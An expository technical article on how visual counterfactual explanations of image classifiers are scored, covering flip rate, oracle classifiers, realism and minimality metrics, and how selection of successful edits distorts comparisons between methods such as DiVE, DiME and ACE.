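# Metrics for realism, minimality and validity of visual counterfactual explanations

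## Counterfactual images and the criteria they are scored on

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It outputs a probability for each class but gives no reasons. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply them. Its best-known method for images is the saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the result. A visual counterfactual explanation is instead an edited copy of the picture that the same classifier assigns to another class. A person can compare the copy with the original to see what the classification depended on. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that has stopped. Knowing that the traffic light mattered is useful, but an engineer also needs to know that its red colour was decisive.

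Suppose a classifier trained to detect smiles labels a portrait of a man with his mouth closed "not smiling", and an editing program alters the portrait until the same classifier labels it "smiling". If the edit only raises the corners of his mouth, the engineer learns little, since a smile detector ought to react to a smile. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls such edits trivial. An edit that flips the label by changing something other than the smile is more instructive. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), for example, the edits suggested that a smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, is called a shortcut, and engineers use counterfactual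 images mainly to find shortcuts. A person affected by a decision, such as someone whose passport photograph a machine has rejected, wants to see what to change.

The input image is x, and f is the explained classifier, whose weights stay fixed throughout. The classifier assigns x to class y = f(x). The counterfactual image x′ should satisfy f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the target class. The probability that f gives to class y′ on image x is p(y′ | x).

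### Why a changed label is not enough

Jacob and colleagues write the search for x′ as the minimisation of a sum:

L_decision(f(x′), y′) + λ · L_dist(x, x′)

The decision loss is small when f confidently assigns x′ to the target class. The distance loss grows as x′ moves away from x, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the decision loss. When λ is very large, the total loss is lowest at x itself. An unedited copy of the portrait looks real and changes nothing, but f still labels it "not smiling", so it explains nothing about f. *Validity* therefore requires that the edit move the image to the target class, according to the explained classifier or a second judge.

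With a moderate λ, and with every pixel free to change, the search usually ends in an adversarial example, which is an input altered imperceptibly so that a classifier errs, without any meaningful change of content. This happens because an image has so many pixels. A colour portrait of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 values. Suppose that near x the raw score for "smiling" changes with each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, at an invented slope of 0.02 upwards or downwards. Shifting every value by a single grey level, 1/255, in whichever direction raises the score then adds 49,152 × 0.02 / 255, or about 3.9. This takes the probability of "smiling" from 12% to 86%, although nobody could see the difference between the two portraits. Real classifiers are not linear, but many small shifts add up in them in the same way.

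The formula does not rule this out. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the difference is semantic, depending on whether the change means anything to a person. The engineer can name and test a raised mouth in the man's portrait, but when altered grey levels flip the label, she has no clue to the cause, even though the noise may well exploit something real about the classifier.

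*Realism*, the requirement that the edited image look like a real image of its kind, is meant to exclude such noise. But an adversarial portrait looks exactly as real as the photograph it came from, so Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in the supplement to *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, apply the requirement to the change as well as to the image. They admit only realistic and plausible changes because noise that people cannot see cannot help them find a spurious correlation. A score computed only on the edited image may therefore miss adversarial noise, which is what the criterion was meant to exclude. Realism also excludes visible artefacts. If an edit leaves a smeared patch on the cheek and the label flips, one cannot tell whether f reacted to the intended change or to an image unlike anything in its training data.

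Now suppose the program discards the portrait and returns a photograph of a different person, who is smiling. The classifier labels it "smiling" and the photograph is real, so it is valid and realistic. But it explains almost nothing, because hair, skin, age, lighting and background have all changed along with the mouth, and any of them might have flipped the label. Some early methods explained a decision by comparing the input with real images of the other class, and Jacob and colleagues object to them for this reason.

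This is why counterfactuals are also scored on *minimality*, the requirement that little changes. Minimality has two parts, and an edit can meet one without the other. Proximity means a small overall change, and sparsity means that few things change. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a picture turned by ninety degrees, which is sparse because only one thing has changed, but far from the original. An edit that makes the man very slightly older, paler, thinner and better lit is close to the original but not sparse, and the reader cannot tell which change mattered.

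Researchers often add other criteria. Diversity (several explanations of one decision should differ from each other) and speed apply more to the editing method as a whole than to a single edited image. A separate criterion, faithfulness, requires the edit to change what the explained classifier relies on. An image can be valid, realistic and minimal without meeting this criterion.

### The editing program

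Since a free search over pixels ends in noise, nearly all current methods search through a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in a dataset. In the simplest arrangement the model G turns a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, into an image G(z). The program adjusts z instead of the pixels, and every candidate it tries is then something that G can draw. Invisible pixel noise is mostly not among those things, while a raised mouth is. Four methods supply most of the scores from 2021 to 2023:

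- DiVE, by Rodríguez and colleagues, compresses the image into a latent vector with a variational autoencoder (a pair of networks, one that compresses and one that rebuilds) and looks for small shifts of that vector that flip the label.
- STEEX, by Jacob and colleagues, draws the image from a map of its regions, with a separate latent vector for each type of region. It keeps the map and changes the vectors.
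- DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise, while gradients from f steer the result towards the target class.
- ACE, by Jeanneret and colleagues, runs an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, which filters out the invisible part of the perturbation, and afterwards restores the input outside the region that changed.

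A generative model that reconstructs a face poorly changes features that have nothing to do with f. Jacob and colleagues measured this effect for DiVE by encoding and reconstructing high-quality portraits without editing them. A face verification network recognised the same person in only 45.9% of the reconstructions. A poor minimality score can therefore reflect reconstruction errors at least as much as the changes needed to alter f's output.

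### Feature vectors and judge networks

Most of the scores use another network to compare images. Each layer of this network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the output of a late layer, written as a list, is the image's feature vector. What the vector captures depends on the network's training. A network trained to recognise people should produce similar vectors for two photographs of the same man, even if he smiles in only one. A network trained to classify objects may produce vectors that depend more on the background.

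The usual way to compare two feature vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, which gives 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the result at 0.96 because the score depends only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

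A judge network, or oracle, can also return a label. An attribute oracle predicts whether an edited portrait shows glasses, a beard or lipstick, since a newly generated image has no human annotations. A second classifier can check the flip itself. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses one to separate flips that carry over to another network from those that exploit peculiarities of the explained one. All of these judges are trained networks that make errors, and they are not always independent of each other. For DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues verified identity with a network pretrained on the face collection VGGFace2, and fine-tuned the same pretrained network to serve as the attribute oracle.

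The table lists the network behind each score.

| Score | Criterion | Network it depends on | Uses the explained classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (FR) | Validity | The explained classifier | Yes |
| Oracle agreement | Validity | A second classifier | No |
| FID, sFID | Realism | An Inception network trained on everyday images | No |
| FVA, FS | Minimality | A face verification network | No |
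| S3 | Minimality | SimSiam, a network trained without labels | No |
| Pixel distance | Minimality | None | No |
| LPIPS | Minimality | A pretrained image network | No |
| COUT | Minimality | The explained classifier | Yes |
| MNAC | Minimality | An attribute oracle | No |
| Correlation Difference (CD) | Minimality | An attribute oracle, together with the dataset's labels | No |

Only flip rate and COUT run the explained classifier f on the images. The other metrics use f at most to select which edits to score, since many papers compute FID, FVA and MNAC over successful edits only. If a different classifier replaced f but the pairs of input and edit stayed the same, and the same edits counted as successful, every realism score and every minimality score except COUT would be unchanged. These scores describe the images, and using them to support a claim about the classifier requires a further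 argument.

### The usual test beds

Most published scores are computed on images of faces. CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which researchers usually reduce to 128 × 128 pixels. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "Smiling", "Male" and "Eyeglasses". The standard tasks are to flip "smile" and to flip "young" (called "age" in some papers), and the classifier being explained is usually a DenseNet121, a common convolutional network. With only two classes, the target is always the opposite of the prediction, so if f has mistaken a smiling man for a serious one, the edit moves his portrait towards the correct label. CelebA-HQ has 30,000 higher-quality portraits with the same 40 attributes, typically at 256 × 256 pixels. The sharper images are harder to edit well, and the sets of test images are much smaller. Jacob and colleagues computed their explanations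 on 2,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ, compared with 19,868 from CelebA.

Some of the scores reflect how often researchers test on faces. FVA and FS require a person whose identity could change, and MNAC and CD require a list of labelled attributes, so none of the four carries over directly to BDD100k. This dataset contains driving scenes, on which the classifier chooses between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". Researchers edit these scenes at 512 × 256 pixels and score the results with S3 and COUT instead. A street scene also offers many more ways to flip the classifier's decision than a face does. In one STEEX example, the same edit turns the traffic light green and switches off the brake lights of the car ahead, so it is unclear whether both changes were necessary.

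ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into everyday object classes, is even harder. Jeanneret and colleagues tried ACE there on three pairs of similar classes: zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), cheetah and cougar, and Egyptian cat and Persian cat. The classifier being explained, a ResNet50, also used the animal's surroundings, so a convincing change of species might require changing the landscape. They concluded that the field still lacked a suitable test bed for images this complex.

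The face tasks are still in use. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for "smile" and "age" on CelebA and CelebA-HQ, using ACE's protocol and target classifiers. It also adds a medical task in which the edit removes a pacemaker from a chest X-ray.

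## Flip rate and what counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually measure validity by the flip rate (FR), the share of attempted edits that the explained classifier assigns to the target class. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write it for N inputs as

FR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

Here x′ᵢ is the edited copy of the i-th input and y′ᵢ is its target class. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the edits that reached their target class. If f labels 92 of 100 edited portraits "smiling", as intended, the flip rate is 92%. The flip rate is also called the flip ratio, success ratio or target accuracy.

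### Any other class, or the target class

A looser definition counts an edit as successful if it changes the prediction at all, so that f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ). *iFlip* (2026), a method for rewriting texts, uses this definition. The two definitions agree when there are only two classes and the target is always the one f did not predict. With more classes, they can give very different success rates. Suppose a program edits 100 photographs of zebras, all of which f classifies correctly, to make f predict "sorrel". f then labels 60 of them "sorrel", 10 "zebra" and 30 something else, such as "ox". The success rate is 90% under the looser definition and 60% under the stricter one. The 30 edits that led to other labels do not show what would make f predict "sorrel", so the stricter definition suits counterfactuals with a chosen target.

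Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, divide the results further. Target accuracy (TA) is the share of edits that f assigns to the target class, original accuracy (OA) is the share that f assigns to the class of the source images, and the remainder, 1 − TA − OA, has landed in some other class. For the zebras the three numbers are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Väth and colleagues edited 300 ImageNet photographs from six source classes, each towards a related target (cheetah to leopard, for instance), and repeated this for seven classifiers. Five of them show the range of outcomes:

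| Explained classifier | Target accuracy | Original accuracy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early convolutional network | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ConvNeXt, a much larger and more accurate one | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Madry, trained to resist adversarial attacks | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SIMCLR, with features learned without labels | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| RandomNet, with random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

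For SIMCLR, more than half the edits left the source class but missed the target. A flip rate that counts every edit that leaves the source class could therefore be close to 100%, even though most of the edits had failed. An engineer who sees many edits leave the source class and miss the target knows that they are strong enough but go in the wrong direction, whereas a high original accuracy (many edited images still classified as the source class) suggests that the edits are too weak.

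In the last row, the remainder of 0.99 is not evidence that the edits changed RandomNet's predictions, because RandomNet classified none of the photographs correctly before they were edited. Original accuracy compares f's prediction for the edited image with the label of the source image, which differs from f's earlier prediction wherever f was wrong.

### Which attempts count

Inputs that f misclassifies can also raise the flip rate. On the face tasks, the target is the opposite of the prediction, so no portrait starts in its target class. If a researcher instead sets the target to the opposite of the human label, every misclassified portrait starts in its target class. With a two-class classifier that is 90% accurate, a program that returns its inputs unchanged would then have a flip rate of 10%.

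Even with targets set from the prediction, we should expect a baseline flip rate above zero. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME's diffusion model on a small random sample of portraits without guidance from f, 8.6% of them flipped. Many of these were presumably close to the decision boundary, where a slight change in the reconstruction is enough to flip the prediction. The flip rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs. For one experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues assembled 320 portraits, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and deliberately included both high-confidence and low-confidence cases. A flip rate from such a sample is not comparable with one from ordinary test images.

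The flip rate also depends on how many attempts a program makes per image and how they are counted. DiME tries three guidance strengths and records a failure only if none of them flips the label. Other experiments produce several edits per image and count each one. Suppose a program makes five attempts per image, each with an independent 40% chance of success. Its flip rate is 40% if we count attempts, but 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, if we count images with at least one success. Väth and colleagues recommend that editing programs discard any edit that f does not assign to the target class. This is sensible for the person who receives the explanation, but if N then includes only the remaining edits, the flip rate is 100% by construction.

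On datasets with many classes, the result also depends on how the target is chosen. When Väth and colleagues replaced related targets with other targets on their list, so that a cheetah might have to become a volcano or a pizza, target accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.72 for ConvNeXt and from 0.90 to 0.55 for Swin-L, another large network. Edits between related classes can also fail. In tests of ACE on ImageNet, Jeanneret and colleagues found flip rates from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair of animals and on whether the method penalised the sum of absolute pixel changes (ℓ1) or the Euclidean distance (ℓ2).

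Finally, with two classes an edit counts as a success as soon as the target probability passes 50%, so an edit at 51% counts as much as one at 99%. Jeanneret and colleagues tried a version of DiME that stops guiding the image once f changes its decision. It flipped 97.3% of the portraits, against 97.9% for the full method, but most of its edits had only just crossed the boundary and contained features of both classes, which made them hard to interpret. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe a portrait that already lies on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a combination of unrelated pixels would flip its label, but they prefer an edit that clearly changes the mouth and leaves everything else alone.

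The mean target probability reveals such cases. For example, two methods may both flip every image but have mean target probabilities of 0.55 and 0.97. *DocVCE* (2025), which edits scanned documents, reports mean confidence alongside the flip ratio.

### Scores computed on successful edits only

Researchers usually compute FID, FVA and MNAC on successful edits only, so the flip rate also determines which images enter these scores. This filter keeps a method that barely changes its inputs from getting excellent similarity scores for its failed edits. However, it also means that each method is scored on a different set of images, and a method that flips few labels will tend to be scored on the easy ones.

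Suppose two methods edit the same 100 portraits, and a score between 0 and 1 measures how similar each edit is to its input:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 easy portraits | Flips all, similarity 0.90 | Flips all, similarity 0.90 |
| 47 harder portraits | Flips none | Flips all, similarity 0.60 |
| 8 remaining portraits | Flips none | Flips none |
| Flip rate | 45% | 92% |
| Mean similarity of successful edits | 0.90 | 0.75 |

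The mean for B is (45 × 0.90 + 47 × 0.60) / 92, or about 0.75. A looks clearly better in a table that omits the flip rate, even though A and B score equally on the easy portraits and only B produces explanations for the harder ones.

Scoring every edit does not solve the problem. If the failed edits are nearly identical to their inputs, with a similarity of 0.98, the mean over all 100 portraits is 0.94 for A and 0.77 for B, so the gap widens. Väth and colleagues, who argue for evaluating methods on all the data, including failures, had a similar result in their experiment. RandomNet had the lowest mean LPIPS of the seven classifiers, 0.26, and therefore the best closeness score, even though none of its edits reached the target.

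A fairer comparison uses only the inputs that both methods flip. In the example, these are the 45 easy portraits, and both methods score 0.90. This excludes the harder portraits, so the flip rates still have to be reported with the scores. Another option is to tune the methods to equal flip rates before comparing them.

Published figures fit this pattern but cannot prove it. For all three pairs of animals in the ACE tests, the variant with the higher flip rate had the lower S3 similarity. For zebra and sorrel, one variant flipped 47% of the images at a similarity of 0.915, and the other flipped 81% at 0.904. Farid and colleagues added two variants of their own method and found a rank correlation of −0.83 between S3 and flip rate, but this is based on only twelve rows from three tasks. Harder images may have lowered the similarity, or, equally possible, larger edits may flip more labels.

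### The recomputation of DiVE

Rodríguez and colleagues had published FID, FVA and MNAC for DiVE but no flip rate. When Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with DiVE, they doubted that the comparison was fair and ran DiVE again. DiVE flipped only 44.6% of the portraits for "smile", while DiME flipped 97.6%. They then gave DiVE 100 optimisation steps per image and called this version DiVE100.

| | DiVE, smile | DiVE100, smile | DiVE, young | DiVE100, young |
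|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.6% | 92.0% | Not reported | 93.4% |
| FVA (higher is better) | 97.3 | 73.4 | 98.2 | 52.2 |
| FID (lower is better) | 29.4 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 39.9 |
| MNAC (lower is better) | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.58 | 4.27 |

For "smile", DiVE's published FVA was one point below DiME's 98.3, but at a comparable flip rate it was about 25 points below. For "young", DiVE's 98.2 beat DiME's 95.3, the only one of six comparisons that DiME lost. DiVE100 scored 52.2 on the same task, so nearly half its successful edits no longer passed as the same person.

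The averages alone cannot show how much of the drop is due to selection. If the portraits that flipped in the first run kept their FVA of 97.3, the additional 47.4% would need an FVA of (92.0 × 73.4 − 44.6 × 97.3) / 47.4, or about 51, to bring the average down to 73.4. But the longer search may also have changed the easy portraits. DiVE stops when f's output comes within a set margin of the target value or when it runs out of steps, so a portrait that had crossed the boundary without reaching the margin would keep changing in the longer run. The comparison is also weaker because the FVA of 97.3 is the figure that Rodríguez and colleagues published, while the flip rate of 44.6% comes from the rerun.

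The flip rate results also disagree, and the difference is unexplained. Rodríguez and colleagues set the limit at 20 steps because, they wrote, more than 90% of the counterfactuals are found by then. If the rerun used the same limit, it found only 48% (44.6 / 92.0) of the flips that 100 steps produced. Jeanneret and colleagues trained the classifiers with DiVE's own code, but other settings or the test images may have differed.

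The other two scores moved less. MNAC for "young" improved slightly, so a higher flip rate does not worsen every score. FID rose by 7.4 points for "smile", even though DiVE100 had about twice as many successful edits and FID is usually lower on larger samples. When Jeanneret and colleagues later tested variants of DiME, they computed FID on the same number of successful edits for each. This removes the effect of sample size, but each variant is still scored only on portraits that it flipped.

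DiME was just as sensitive to its settings. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied it to CelebA-HQ for the comparison with ACE, it flipped 41% of the portraits at its default settings. Increasing a scale parameter in its loss function raised the rate to 97%. On the driving scenes of BDD100k, the highest rate they reached was 90.5%. A low flip rate may thus mean only that nobody has tuned the method for the dataset. Any similarity score computed at the default settings would also have covered only the minority of portraits that DiME flipped.

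Later comparisons have the same difficulty. Jeanneret and colleagues state that ACE succeeds on at least 95% of images, apparently excluding ImageNet. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports flip rates of 63.45% for ACE and 94.55% for DiME on the "age" attribute of CelebA-HQ. ACE has the better similarity score (S3) there, 0.988 against 0.920. If that average covers only successful edits, it leaves out more than a third of ACE's portraits, and if it covers all edits, it may include many that changed too little to flip the label. Either way, the lower flip rate probably raises ACE's S3.

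### Rates near 100%

Once every method flips nearly every label, this distortion largely disappears, but the flip rate is also no longer useful for ranking the methods. On BDD100k, STEEX reached 99.5% and both variants of ACE reached 99.9%, which would be five failures versus one in a test of 1,000 images. A high flip rate is also weak evidence of image quality. ACE's intermediate images can contain visible artefacts before the final clean-up, yet for "smile" on CelebA they flipped f in 99.82% of cases, compared with 99.86% for the finished edits.

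An adversarial attack can also score 100%, because FR depends only on f's decision on the edited image. The portrait with grey levels shifted by 1/255 counts as a full success. Its pixel distance is also low, since the change is tiny. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found experimentally that several metrics wrongly rated such tiny changes above better counterfactuals.

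Searching through a generative model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output can also fluctuate locally among realistic images. A search for the smallest realistic change that flips the label may exploit such a fluctuation, and the edit then reveals little about how f behaves elsewhere. More optimisation against f can make this worse, because the same f guides the search and determines whether the edit succeeds.

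Some researchers have therefore adopted stricter criteria for success. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* ranks the features a classifier may be using by "verified" flips, in which the edit changes the classifier's decision and demonstrably changes the intended feature. Väth and colleagues keep target accuracy but also test the edits on other classifiers. AlexNet's target accuracy was 0.99, but the other classifiers agreed with it on fewer than half of the edits that counted toward that score.

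## Oracle classifiers as a check on validity

A second classifier can often distinguish a raised mouth from invisible noise, which the flip rate cannot do. Two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights end up with different weights, so noise computed from one need not affect the other. A raised mouth should change the label in both, because both have learned what a smile looks like. Hvilshøj and colleagues base their check on the assumption that tiny adversarial-like changes are very specific to one model, while meaningful changes carry over to others. They call the second classifier the oracle.

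The oracle replaces a person who would look at each edited image and name its class. It is cheaper than human labelling but less reliable, and many researchers don't use one. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) reran five editing methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, with nine network architectures and every possible target class, but measured validity only with the network being explained.

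### Three ways to count agreement

Let o be the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues define the *oracle score* over N edits as

Oracle score = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = o(x′ᵢ)]

The verbal definition of the oracle score is the share of edits that both classifiers assign to the target class, but the formula only requires the two labels to match. With two classes, the two definitions agree if N counts only valid edits, which is how Hvilshøj and colleagues compute the score.

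Väth and colleagues prefer *oracle target accuracy* (OTA), the share of edits that the oracle assigns to the target class:

OTA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[o(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

This formula does not contain f, so an edit that does not flip f's prediction still counts as a success if o assigns it to the target class.

The *non-adversarial rate* (NA) of Bender and colleagues is the share of edits that flipped f's prediction that also cross the oracle's decision boundary. Their oracle is a distilled copy of f, a new network that starts from different random weights and learns to reproduce f's outputs.

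Consider 100 edits in a task with two classes:

| | Oracle: target class | Oracle: original class |
|---|---|---|
| Explained classifier: target class | 50 | 30 |
| Explained classifier: original class | 5 | 15 |

The flip rate is 80%. The two classifiers agree on 65 of the 100 edits, 50 that both assign to the target class and 15 that neither does, so the oracle score over all edits is 65%. Over the 80 valid edits, the score is 50/80, or 62.5%. This would also be the non-adversarial rate if the oracle were a distilled copy of f. The oracle assigns 50 + 5 of the 100 edits to the target class, so oracle target accuracy is 55%.

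The 65% includes 15 edits that failed with both classifiers. Such failures can make up the entire score. If f and o give the same label to 95 of 100 unedited portraits, a program that returns the portraits unchanged has an oracle score of 95%, although its flip rate is zero and its oracle target accuracy is only 5%. Väth and colleagues reject the oracle score because it counts agreement regardless of class.

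Restricting the score to valid edits removes the joint failures, but the flip rate must then be reported as well. When Bender and colleagues explained a classifier for blond hair, ACE had a non-adversarial rate of 80.4% and DiME 64.1%, but ACE flipped 51% of the portraits and DiME 92%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that both networks assign to the target class, which is about 41% for ACE and 59% for DiME. In the worked example, this product is 80% × 62.5%, or 50%.

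### Digits and faces

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested their score on three editing methods, which they chose to range from small, unrealistic changes to large, realistic ones:

- GB changes the pixels directly by gradient descent and penalises the total change.
- GL does the same but also uses an autoencoder to pull the image towards a typical example of the target class.
- GEN uses an invertible network, which both classifies images and generates them. It corrects the image's internal code until the class changes, then runs the network backwards to obtain the edited image.

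The two datasets were MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, and CelebA-HQ, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, where the edits added or removed makeup. The pixel distance in the table is the sum of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances between the input and the edited image, so lower values mean smaller changes.

| | GB | GL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel distance | 16.1 | 42.8 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, oracle score | 73.4% | 37.7% | 93.1% |
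| MNIST, oracle score with rescaled pixels and retrained networks | 48.3% | 38.5% | 91.9% |
| CelebA-HQ, pixel distance | 147.0 | 344.0 | 684.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, flip rate | 96.1% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| CelebA-HQ, oracle score | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

GB ranks first and GEN last by pixel distance on both datasets, whereas GEN ranks first by oracle score. GL changes the images more than twice as much as GB but has by far the lowest agreement, so larger changes do not by themselves raise the oracle score.

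The right baseline for GL's 32.8% on the faces is perhaps 10%, not the 50% expected from guessing. The target is always the opposite of f's first prediction, so if the edits never affected the oracle, the two classifiers would agree afterwards only on the portraits where they had disagreed before. Some of GL's edits therefore probably did change the oracle's prediction to the target class, though about two thirds of those that flipped f left the oracle predicting the original class.

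GB's 82.8% is harder to reconcile with the premise. Its edits to the faces are the smallest of the three, and Hvilshøj and colleagues regard them as adversarial-like, yet its score is only seven points below GEN's. Either much of the noise also affected the oracle, or the small changes contained some of the appearance of makeup. The score can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Both MNIST rows of oracle scores come from the same edited digits. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel scale from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and trained new networks for it, GB's score fell by 25 points. The best method stayed the same, which they confirmed with ten independently initialised models. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one experiment than across papers that used different oracles.

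GEN also explains a different classifier from the other two methods, because its invertible network is itself the classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may come from the architectures. The table is therefore evidence of how the scores behave, but it provides little evidence about which editing method is better.

### A committee of ImageNet classifiers

Because any single oracle can be wrong, Väth and colleagues used several. They explained each of their seven ImageNet classifiers in turn and used the others, except SIMCLR, as oracles to check the edits. They considered combining the oracles into one but reported their results separately. The table gives oracle target accuracy for five explained classifiers and four of the oracles, with f's target accuracy for comparison.

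| Explained classifier | Target accuracy | OTA by Madry | OTA by AlexNet | OTA by ConvNeXt | OTA by Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 0.84 | – | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.32 | – | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.36 | – | 0.54 |
| Swin-L | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.64 | – |
| RandomNet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Madry, the classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, has a lower target accuracy than the three ordinary classifiers below it, but the oracles assign about twice as many of its edits to the target class as they do for AlexNet. Since small perturbations do not change a robust classifier's prediction, the search has to make larger changes that show some features of the target class. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) treats robustness as necessary for counterfactuals found by searching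 directly in pixel space.

The oracles' own accuracy limits these scores. Madry classifies only 57.9% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, against 87.8% for ConvNeXt. Madry's OTA of 0.30 should therefore be compared with a ceiling of roughly 0.6. Similar networks may also agree more often. ConvNeXt and Swin-L, two large classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, accept more of each other's edits than Madry or AlexNet do.

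RandomNet, the network with random weights, serves as a control. When it was used as the oracle, the share of edits it assigned to the target class was zero to two decimals, whichever classifier the edits were meant to explain. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so an untrained oracle almost never picks the target class. In a two-class task with balanced targets, an oracle that always gave the same label would have an OTA of 50%, so scores near 50% on a two-class face task are much weaker evidence than the same scores on ImageNet.

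When RandomNet was the explained classifier, it assigned none of the edited images to the target class, yet the oracles assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class. At each step, the editing method uses Madry's gradients to compute a direction in which to change the image, then rotates that direction until it lies within 30 degrees of the direction given by f's gradients. This technique, called cone projection, is meant to suppress noise in f's gradients. RandomNet's gradients carry no information about the classes, so all the features of the target class came from Madry.

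Väth and colleagues then repeated the experiment without cone projection. The OTA of RandomNet's edits fell to between 0.00 and 0.04. AlexNet still had a target accuracy of 0.98, but the trained oracles assigned only 3% to 10% of its edits to the target class. When f alone guides the search, most flips do not carry over to other networks, as the premise implies. But the result also shows that a method can raise OTA without explaining f any better, by letting another network add features of the target class to the image, whether or not f uses them.

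Väth and colleagues attribute a low OTA to the classifiers rather than the editing method. They conclude that most of the classifiers rely on features that do not truly matter for the class, and that users should trust these classifiers less. The classifiers cannot be the whole explanation, since cone projection alone raised the OTA of AlexNet's edits from about 0.03 to 0.32 with Madry as the oracle and AlexNet unchanged. A low score may be due to the classifier, the search or the oracle.

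### Blurring the edited image

Another check uses only f, but alters the edit before measuring validity again. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) apply a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and call the resulting measure denoised validity. If noise brightens one pixel by a grey level and darkens the next by the same amount, blurring nearly cancels both changes, whereas a mouth raised across twenty pixels remains visible. A large drop in validity after blurring would therefore suggest an adversarial edit.

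They tested the check on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and microscope images of blood cells. PGD is a standard adversarial attack, ExpGAN edits with a generative model, and CEM optimises the image directly. Mirror-CFE, which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, moves the image's feature vector across f's decision boundary and generates an image from the result. The table shows Mirror-CFE's edits just after the class changes.

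| Validity before → after blurring | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| ExpGAN | 1.00 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
| CEM | 0.03 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.44 |
| Mirror-CFE | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

Chowdhury and colleagues describe PGD as overlaying the image with noise and ExpGAN as producing pictures that resemble the target class. Yet PGD's edits survive blurring better than ExpGAN's on all three datasets. PGD's changes are large (on MNIST it has the highest pixel distance of all the methods), and a blur removes only fine detail. Mirror-CFE's near-perfect scores don't rule out adversarial edits either. Chowdhury and colleagues call two of the three early clothing edits they display adversarial, as well as the one early edit of a blood cell.

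Blurring alone also changes f's predictions. It raises CEM's validity on the blood cells from 14% to 44%, so many images reached the target class only because they were blurred. Blurring is also likely to make some valid edits appear invalid by removing real fine detail. For example, an age classifier may properly respond to wrinkles, and an edit that adds wrinkles could lose its effect once they are smoothed away.

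### Regressors and shared weaknesses

A regressor outputs a number instead of a class, so there is no label to flip. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, adapted the oracle score to a network that estimates age from a portrait. They edited portraits from CelebA-HQ so that people labelled "young" would appear to be 80 and the others 10. They then measured the mean absolute difference between the estimates of the explained regressor r and of a second regressor o:

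Oracle MAE = (1/N) · Σᵢ |r(x′ᵢ) − o(x′ᵢ)|

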